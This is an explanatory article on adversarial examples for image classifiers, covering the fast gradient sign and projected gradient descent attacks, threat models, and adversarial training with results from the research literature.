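# Projected gradient descent attacks and adversarial training: what robustness to small pixel changes covers

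## Small pixel changes that fool image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers of the past decade and more are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Someone who knows a network's inner workings can alter every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the network will return a different label, often with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, which means an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The standard way to find such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD), a search in many small steps. The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on the images that the attack produces.

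The best-known case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, a leading network of that year, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then changed the pixel values by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

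### Images, networks and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), each usually a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers each.

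A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, applies a simple rule to each sum (a common one replaces negative results with zero), and passes the new list on. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Training means finding good values for the weights, which are collectively written as θ.

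Training uses a measure of error called the loss, written L(θ, x, y). It is a number that is low when the network with weights θ gives image x its correct label y, and high when it does not. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so it is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss rises or falls as one number changes. Training uses the slopes with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, uses the slopes with respect to the input (3,072 of them for a CIFAR-10 image), and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both sets of slopes, so anyone who can train a network can also attack it.

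### The first gradient attacks

Two groups published attacks of this kind in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked mainly on malicious software and used digits as an illustration. They trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, on 100 MNIST images of 3s and 7s. Then they followed the gradient of its score, changing a "3" by a total of 10 grey levels at each step and by no more than 5,000 across the whole image. The classifier eventually labelled the image a "7", although it looked only faintly like one. The same method got malicious PDF files past a linear classifier almost every time by adding five to ten keywords, so the weakness is not limited to images or deep networks.

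In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that small pixel changes can fool deep networks, and they named the altered images adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search succeeded for every image on all the networks they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, labels ordinary ImageNet photographs "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065, or less than two brightness levels out of 255.

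The direction of these changes matters much more than their size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until people could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples made for one MNIST model also fooled a different one between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. An attacker who cannot look inside a network can therefore build a substitute and create adversarial examples for it, which may also fool the original.

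### What the attacker may do

Whether a network is robust depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. An attacker with no restrictions could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask that every defence come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivial to refute.

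The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's weights and gradients and the details of its defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and can typically only submit images and observe the answers. Researchers mostly test against white-box attacks because these are the strongest, and because designers of secure systems have long assumed that an enemy will learn how the system works. A network that withstands every white-box attack under some limit also withstands every black-box attack under that limit, but one that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box attacks.

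The pixel limit restricts the attacker's abilities. The perturbation δ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the image. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, and three norms matter most here. The table applies them to two perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Norm | How to compute it | All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | One black pixel turns white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | the largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
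| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | sum of all changes, ignoring sign | 96.4 | 3 |

Which changes count as small depends on the norm. Under L2, the two changes are almost the same size. The single white pixel is 32 times larger than the other change under L-infinity and 32 times smaller under L1.

Most work on images uses the L-infinity norm with a limit ε (epsilon), so no value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. An attack succeeds if the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y, the L-infinity norm of δ is at most ε, and every value of x + δ is still between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10 the common limit is 8/255, which is eight brightness levels, or about 3% of the range, so a value stored as 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. On ImageNet the common limit is 4/255.

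Researchers chose this limit partly because it is convenient. Each pixel value has its own permitted interval, independent of the others, so a program can check or enforce the limit one value at a time. They also chose it as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". If a change is too small to alter what the picture shows, the original label is still correct, and a computer can score any number of altered images without anyone looking at them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, recall in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that the limit in the 2014 panda paper was intended as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

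The limit is a rough model of human sight. Gilmer and colleagues point out that sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change under any of these norms. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be undetectable, and found none. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a behavioural study, compared the whole family of norms with people's judgements of which changes are small, and none matched. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, called the set of permitted changes a nice device for basic research but "not the real game".

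The best defence of limiting attacks to small pixel changes is that a network that fails this restricted test will almost certainly fail a realistic one too. This makes it a reasonable first test, but passing it is not enough. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness to small bounded changes does not imply robustness to an attacker with fewer restrictions.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

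Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. Suppose a network gets 9,500 of 10,000 test images right, and an attack within a limit of 8/255 makes it misclassify 9,000 of those. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 5%. An image that the network gets wrong unaltered counts as wrong in both measures, because the attacker may leave it unchanged.

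Robust accuracy is hard to measure because it depends on whether any permitted change to each image causes an error, which is usually infeasible to compute for a large network. Running an attack gives an estimate instead. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack may have missed one. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

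### Why many tiny changes add up

It may seem strange that a change of 3% per pixel could matter so much. The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues gave starts from the simplest possible classifier, a single weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Take a CIFAR-10 image, so that n is 3,072, and let the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. The attacker may move each input by 8/255, or about 0.031. Moving one input of average weight shifts the score by 0.031 × 0.01, which is about 0.0003 and makes no difference to anything. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every input whose weight is positive and lower every input whose weight is negative. All 3,072 contributions then push the score in the same direction, and the total is

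ε × (average absolute weight) × n = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If a score above zero means "cat" and the picture had a score of 0.5, lowering the score in this way takes it well below zero and changes the label. The L-infinity size of the change is the same whether one input or all of them change by a given amount, but the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, as long as the average weight stays the same.

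The same arithmetic explains why random noise has little effect. If each input goes up or down with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical total is about 0.0003 times the square root of 3,072, or 0.017, which is about 55 times smaller than the total an attacker achieves with changes of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear model, a logistic regression that distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at 0.25, the worst-case change raised the error rate to 99%. A change of 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels and is plainly visible. They justified this limit on the grounds that MNIST images are almost pure black and white and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

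### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not one weighted sum, but close to a given image its loss behaves roughly like one, with the gradient in place of the weights:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the dot means: multiply each change by its slope and add up the results. To make this sum as large as the limit permits, the attacker moves every pixel value by the full ε, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

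δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

In FGSM, the attacker computes the gradient once, multiplies its signs by ε, adds the result to the image, and clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. This single step replaces the lengthy search that Szegedy and colleagues ran for each image.

With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) caused a maxout network (a deep network of the time) to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A similar network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87% of the altered images at an ε of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values. Training on random noise of the same size did not help, and networks trained that way still misclassified between 86% and 90% of the FGSM images.

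Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the success of a method as crude as FGSM shows that networks fail because they are too linear, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and compute a plain weighted sum within each one. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its FGSM counterpart should share a region. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every boundary on the straight line between the two and found that the line crossed many regions, generally more than a line in a random direction did. The slopes along the line differed from the slopes at its start by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were also more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times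 fewer regions along a line, although the explanation suggests they should be less linear.

This is strong evidence against excess linearity as the cause. The weighted-sum argument probably still holds, because thousands of small changes can add up even in a network whose gradient varies along the way, provided enough of them keep increasing the loss. But the result does expose a weakness in FGSM, which uses the gradient at the original image for the whole step, even though that gradient is badly out of date by the end. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as the one-step case of PGD, a stronger attack that takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

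## The projected gradient descent attack on one image

Given an image x with correct label y, a PGD attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ whose values all lie between −ε and ε

The permitted images form a box centred on x, with one dimension for each pixel value and sides 2ε long. PGD starts somewhere in this box and takes small steps to increase the loss, returning to the box whenever a step goes outside.

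### The algorithm

The attacker first adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, then repeats five operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
2. Keep only the sign of each slope, +1 or −1.
3. Move each pixel value by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip each value to within ε of the original.
5. Clip each value to the valid range from 0 to 1.

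Mądry and colleagues write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps. The symbol Π stands for projection, which means replacing a point outside the permitted set with the nearest point inside it. Under an L-infinity limit each pixel value has its own interval, so projection amounts to the two clipping operations, and their order makes no difference.

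In full, with restarts from new random points:

```
input: image x, label y, weights θ, limit ε, step size α,
       number of steps T, number of restarts R

repeat R times:
    z = x + random values between −ε and ε
    z = clip(z, 0, 1)
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of L(θ, z, y) with respect to z
        z = z + α · sign(g)
        z = clip(z, x − ε, x + ε)
        z = clip(z, 0, 1)
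        if the network's label for z is not y:
            return z
return "no adversarial example found"
```

An older attack, the basic iterative method, also takes many steps but starts from the original image. Carlini and colleagues consider it nearly identical to PGD.

The word "descent" is confusing here because the attack raises the loss, while gradient descent in training lowers it. Raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative, so PGD is projected gradient descent on the negative loss. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) note that the steps are really ascent but keep the familiar name.

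### Two pixels in brightness levels

Suppose ε is 8 levels and α is 2 levels. One pixel in the original image has a value of 100 and another has a value of 252, and the slope is positive for both at every step. The table uses whole numbers for simplicity, although PGD treats brightness as continuous.

| | Original value 100 | Original value 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted range | 92 to 108 | 244 to 255 |
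| Random start | 105 | 253 |
| Step 1 | 107 | 255 |
| Step 2 | 109, clipped to 108 | 257, clipped to 255 |
| Step 3 | 110, clipped to 108 | 257, clipped to 255 |

The first value stays at 108 while its slope is positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn that slope negative, the next step lowers the value to 106. The ε limit alone would let the second value rise to 260, but pixel values in this image can't exceed 255, so it stops there.

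Seven steps of 2 levels can move a pixel at most 14 levels, and the first pixel's permitted range is 16 levels wide. If the random start puts that pixel at 92, seven steps can raise it no higher than 106. About one random start in eight leaves a pixel too far from the edge the attack is moving it toward for seven steps to reach. Twenty steps can move a pixel up to 40 levels, enough to cross the whole range and come back.

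### Why PGD uses only the sign

The weighted-sum argument behind FGSM justifies using the sign of the gradient for a single small step. The argument is weaker over many steps, because it might be better to move a pixel with a steep slope further than one with a slope near zero. The practical reason Mądry and colleagues give for using the sign is that it makes the step size easier to choose. Every pixel moves by exactly α, regardless of the size of its gradient.

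Taking the sign of the gradient discards information. With two pixels, it leaves only eight possible directions of movement, so a step can point well away from the steepest route (*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack*, 2021). *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared signed steps with raw gradients on a CIFAR-10 network that had been through adversarial training, using seven steps, a limit of 8/255 and a step size tuned separately for each version of the attack. Raw gradients gave lower robust accuracy for the first three steps, but by the seventh it was 44.54% with raw gradients and 43.19% with signs. By then signed steps had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of their range, compared with 59.1% for raw gradients, which left many values near where they began. Signed steps were the stronger attack in 15 of 19 further comparisons across networks and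 limits, usually by less than two percentage points.

Clipping seems to be part of the reason raw gradients perform poorly. Yang and colleagues also tried a version that keeps an unclipped running total of the raw steps and clips only the copy that the network classifies. This lowered robust accuracy to 42.88%, making it a slightly stronger attack than ordinary PGD. So using the sign is convenient and works well, but an attacker can do without it.

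### Step size and number of steps

A very large step moves each pixel from one edge of its range to the other, while a very small one may never reach an edge. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) tried step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 150 steps and ten random starts for each, and ε/10 did best on average. Gowal and colleagues found fixed steps of about that size suboptimal on every dataset and model they tested. They usually start with Adam, an update rule common in training that adapts the step for each pixel, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters, but they say these settings need tuning for each network.

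Step size and number of steps must be chosen together, because their product is the furthest that any pixel can move. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used 40 steps of 2ε/40, so that every pixel could just reach every permitted value. Mądry and colleagues allowed a little more movement when they tested different limits, using 100 steps of 2.5ε/100. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of ε/4 with three restarts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

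| Attack | Step size | Steps | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | ε/30 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, in training | ε/4 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Sharma and Chen | ε/20 | 40 | 2ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, varying limits | ε/40 | 100 | 2.5ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |

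Any attack that travels less than 2ε can leave some pixels short of the far edge of their allowed range. This matters less on MNIST than it appears from the table, because most pixels there are pure black or white. They can move in only one direction, so their range is ε wide.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the network. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ImageNet network with ε at 4/255 and steps of ε/4, and the median image needed three steps. Most of the images on which a defended network fails also need few steps, but some need thousands. Nobody can tell in advance which ones, so the usual advice for a careful test is to run 1,000 steps or more.

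Many of those steps are wasted. When PGD with a fixed step size finds no adversarial example, it often ends up alternating between two images at the edge of the box, one on each side of the point it is climbing towards. The algorithm is deterministic after its random start, so once it returns to an earlier image, it repeats the same sequence forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack as soon as an image recurs, which saved up to 96% of the computation and gave exactly the same robust accuracy.

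A simpler check, which Carlini and colleagues recommend, is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack was too short. In Durgule's experiments, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step, which suggests that 20 steps were enough for those small networks.

### Restarts

The result of PGD depends on its starting point. Gowal and colleagues give an example with a classifier that has one input and three classes. Lowering the input by ε produces a wrong label, while raising it by ε brings another class's score close to the correct class's score without changing the label. The loss rises in both directions, so a run that starts in the upper half of the allowed range moves to the upper edge and stays there. One random start succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds 75% of the time.

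With restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several random points and counts the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues report the effect on an MNIST network that they had trained on PGD examples:

| | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% robust accuracy | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty starts of 40 steps need eight times as much computation as one run of 100 steps, so the comparison is not fair. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning everything else with a single start, then using any remaining computing time for restarts.

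### Targeted attacks and the choice of loss

The attack described so far is untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen wrong label t instead:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, t)) )

(The superscript t still counts steps.) This version is actual gradient descent. Reaching one particular label is harder than causing any error, but targeted runs are useful even to an attacker who doesn't mind which error results. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn, so the attempts can't all go towards a class that looks promising but can't be reached. They tested the idea on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, while MultiTargeted always did. They prove that MultiTargeted will always find an existing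 adversarial example for linear classifiers, but they have no such proof for deep networks.

The attacker also chooses which loss to climb. Let z_y be the network's score for the correct class and z_i its score for class i. Two losses are common:

cross-entropy = −z_y + log(Σᵢ exp(z_i))

margin loss = −z_y + (highest score among the wrong classes)

Cross-entropy is the loss used in ordinary training. The margin loss, also called the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. Suppose a network gives "cat" a score of 5, "dog" 3 and "truck" 0 for a picture of a cat. The cross-entropy is about 0.13 and the margin loss is 3 − 5 = −2. The label changes when the margin loss rises above zero. Cross-entropy has no fixed threshold for this when there are more than two classes, and its gradient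 shrinks towards zero when the network is very confident in the correct label.

The choice between cross-entropy and the margin loss makes little difference for most networks. In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack a network they had trained on PGD examples, and listed standard attacks for comparison. With 100 steps and 50 restarts, robust accuracy was 89.62% with cross-entropy and 89.71% with the margin loss. In the companion contest for CIFAR-10, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), 20 steps from a single start gave 47.04% with cross-entropy and 47.76% with the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues found the margin loss slightly better in some cases and use it by default.

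### What 100,000 restarts found

PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the box. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, which are points where every small move lowers the loss, and if PGD reaches a low one, it stays there. Before 2017, researchers mostly assumed that the maximisation was too hard to solve and used one-step approximations such as FGSM instead.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, starting each run from a random point in the box, and recorded the loss at each step. The loss rose at a similar rate in every run and levelled off after a small number of steps. The final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

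They then took five images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each one until the loss stopped rising. They did this for an ordinary network and for one trained on PGD examples. For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, and no run ended far above the rest. The losses were much lower on the networks trained on PGD examples.

The runs did not all reach the same maximum. Their final images were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be. For CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, that is an L2 distance of roughly 1.4, compared with about 3.5 between the two most distant corners. The directions to different maxima were close to perpendicular. The loss was lower in the middle of a straight line from one maximum to another, so the maxima were separate. Even there, the loss was well above its value at a random point.

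Some of the perturbations even pointed, on balance, against the gradient at the original image, so an attacker who relied on that gradient alone would not have found them. When Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM and PGD directly, FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the original image, but PGD always reached a higher loss by the edge of the box.

### The first-order conjecture

If 100,000 runs of PGD all reach about the same loss, a better attack may not reach a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find significantly higher maxima than PGD. Such attacks are called first-order, because a gradient is a first derivative. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other first-order attack under the same limit on pixel changes. They compared this with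 cryptography, where a code counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it, even though an attacker with unlimited power could.

The two contests tested this conjecture on networks trained on PGD examples. On the MNIST network, PGD with 50 restarts left 89.62% robust accuracy in November 2017. By the time the contest closed in 2022, the best attack of any kind had lowered that to 88.00%. Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% just by tuning PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network, PGD with ten restarts left 45.21%, and their MultiTargeted attack, which also uses only gradients, left 44.03%. Years of work by specialists therefore lowered robust accuracy by between one and two percentage points compared with plain PGD with restarts, which is good support for the conjecture on these two networks.

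The clustering of losses is weaker support for trusting a single run. On the MNIST network, one run of 100 steps left accuracy at 92.52%, nearly three points higher than 50 runs did. This can happen even when the losses are tightly clustered, because an image close to the boundary between two labels can change label with a very small rise in loss. Durgule found a related problem, that average loss curves looked similar for adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies.

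Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. Random restarts are a poor way to find them. If the starting points that lead to such a peak filled one millionth of the box, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time. In a talk on the same work, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, they gave a key caveat that they had checked the reliability of their attacks only from a first-order perspective.

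The conjecture also does not cover attacks that work without gradients, which matter most when a network's gradients are a poor guide to where its errors lie. Mądry and colleagues saw this in their own MNIST network. Under an L2 limit, PGD found few adversarial examples, but an attack that used only the network's predicted labels found many more.

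## The 2017 experiment: training networks on attacked images

If PGD reliably finds the worst permitted change to an image, a defender can run it during training and teach the network to label the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried this with FGSM in 2014, but attacks with more steps still fooled the resulting networks. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, and their method became the standard defence.

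### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average of L(θ, x, y) over the training images as low as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause by changing it:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the image's worst-case loss, which the attacker tries to find and the defender tries to keep low by choosing the network's weights. Min-max objectives like this long predate deep learning and go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

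Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a deep network, so the training loop approximates both. PGD stands in for the maximisation and gradient descent on the weights for the minimisation:

```
input: labelled training images, limit ε, step size α,
       number of attack steps K, learning rate η

start with random weights θ
repeat until training ends:
    take a batch of training images
    for each image x with label y in the batch:
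        x_adv = image after K steps of PGD from a random start near x
    g = average gradient of L(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to θ
    θ = θ − η · g
```

The loop has to generate new adversarial examples for every batch, because the weights keep changing and old examples stop working. Mądry and colleagues used no restarts in training, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

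### Danskin's theorem

The loop treats an attacked image like any other training image and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on it. It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, because a different perturbation may be the worst one after the weights change.

Danskin's theorem, a 1967 result in optimisation, addresses this problem. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights is the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with δ* held fixed. The worst perturbation shifts when the weights change, but because δ* already maximises the loss, the shift has a negligible effect on the loss for a small change in the weights. A small enough step down the gradient at δ* therefore lowers the worst-case loss.

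Real networks do not meet these conditions. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common function that replaces negative values with zero, has a kink at zero where its slope jumps. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the highest point of some smaller region of the box, so the theorem holds for an attacker confined to that region. Each training step therefore makes progress against a real adversarial example, but the loss may still rise elsewhere in the box. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the gradient at the wrong maximum is zero, so training cannot proceed.

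When several examples tie for the highest loss, the gradient at one of them may not give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had derived from the theorem that it always does, but Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Suppose, as an invented example, that a network has two weights and an image has two equally bad perturbations, A and B. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two weights are 3 and 1 at A, and −1 and 1 at B. Training on A with learning rate η lowers the first weight by 3η and the second by η. The loss at A falls by 10η, but the loss at B rises by 3η − η = 2η. An attacker who switches to B can now cause a higher loss than before, however small η is.

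Lowering only the second weight would have reduced the loss at both A and B. Latorre and colleagues' remedy is to find the best weighted mix of the gradients at several adversarial examples, a method that *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) later adapted to text. In the invented case, a quarter of A's gradient plus three quarters of B's gives slopes of 0 and 1, so training would lower the second weight and leave the first unchanged.

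Exact ties are probably rare, but PGD finds many separate maxima with nearly the same loss, and an ordinary training step can have the same effect on near-ties. Danskin's theorem is a good reason to try the simple loop, but it does not prove that the loop will succeed. In practice, the loop works better than the theory can explain. In the 2017 runs, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily. Latorre and colleagues concede that PGD training beats their method on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers.

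### Results on CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used two versions of a residual network (ResNet), a standard design for image classifiers. The second version had layers ten times wider. They trained each version separately on ordinary images, FGSM images and seven-step PGD images, with ε at 8 brightness levels. The table gives the accuracy of the wide network on all 10,000 test images.

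| Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8%, but it also raised the error rate on unaltered images from 4.8% to 12.7%. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory", since an attacker could cause an error on more than half of the images.

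Attackers who could not see inside the network did much worse. When Mądry and colleagues made PGD images on a separately trained copy of the network, the original still classified 64.2% of them correctly. It classified 86.0% correctly when the images were made on a network with ordinary training, almost matching its accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why FGSM training failed

The network trained on FGSM images classified more attacked images correctly (95.1%) than unaltered ones (90.3%), so the attack was making the images easier to classify. FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label in a single full-size step, and the perturbations are so alike that a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label from them, an effect known as label leaking. This does not protect the network against other perturbations of the same size, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

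Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the failure while training a ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, on CIFAR-10 images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8/255. For about 22 epochs (passes through the training data), the method seemed to work. Accuracy under PGD reached 40.1%, and the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, had named this sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting.

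FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient is the same throughout the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. It dropped sharply when the collapse happened. Training had lowered the loss by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at the original image no longer led to the adversarial examples that still existed. The same thing happened in a network with a single layer and a few filters, so the collapse does not require a deep network.

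### MNIST and the size of the network

Mądry and colleagues got much better results on MNIST. With ordinary training, a small network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.3. After PGD training, its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack.

This robustness depends heavily on the limit used in training. Accuracy dropped sharply once ε went slightly above 0.3, possibly because the first layer had learned brightness thresholds suited to exactly that limit. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined more gradually beyond 8 levels. Both networks did at least as well under smaller limits as under the training limit.

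PGD training also requires a larger network than ordinary training. A simple boundary may separate the images of two classes but cut through the boxes around them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to be more complicated. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. Small networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label.

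On CIFAR-10, widening the network mainly improved its results on the training images. The average loss on attacked training images was 1.11 for the narrow network, which corresponds to a probability of about 33% for the correct label, and 0.0218 for the wide one, or about 98%. On test images, widening the network raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Lack of capacity can't explain why the wide network resisted attacks almost perfectly on its training images but failed on more than half of the attacked test images.

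### Tested robustness and proved robustness

The min-max objective would give a guarantee if someone could compute it exactly. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the correct label has a probability above 50%, so if an image's worst-case loss is below 0.69, no permitted change to that image can cause an error. But PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Finding the exact value is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network. The 45.8% is therefore only a test result, and a stronger attack could lower it.

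Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the loss used in adversarial training. Defenders want few errors, but an error count has no useful gradient, so the attacker and defender both use cross-entropy instead. Robey and colleagues argue that this substitution voids the objective's guarantees. Suppose one permitted change to a picture of a cat gives probabilities of 36% for "cat" and 32% each for "dog" and "truck", while another gives 45% for "cat" and 55% for "dog". The losses are 1.02 and 0.80, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy will choose the first change, which leaves the label correct, over the second, which causes an error. In their alternative, the attacker looks for misclassification directly while the defender lowers an ordinary training loss. Networks trained this way were about as robust as those from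 standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robust accuracy on new images late in training.

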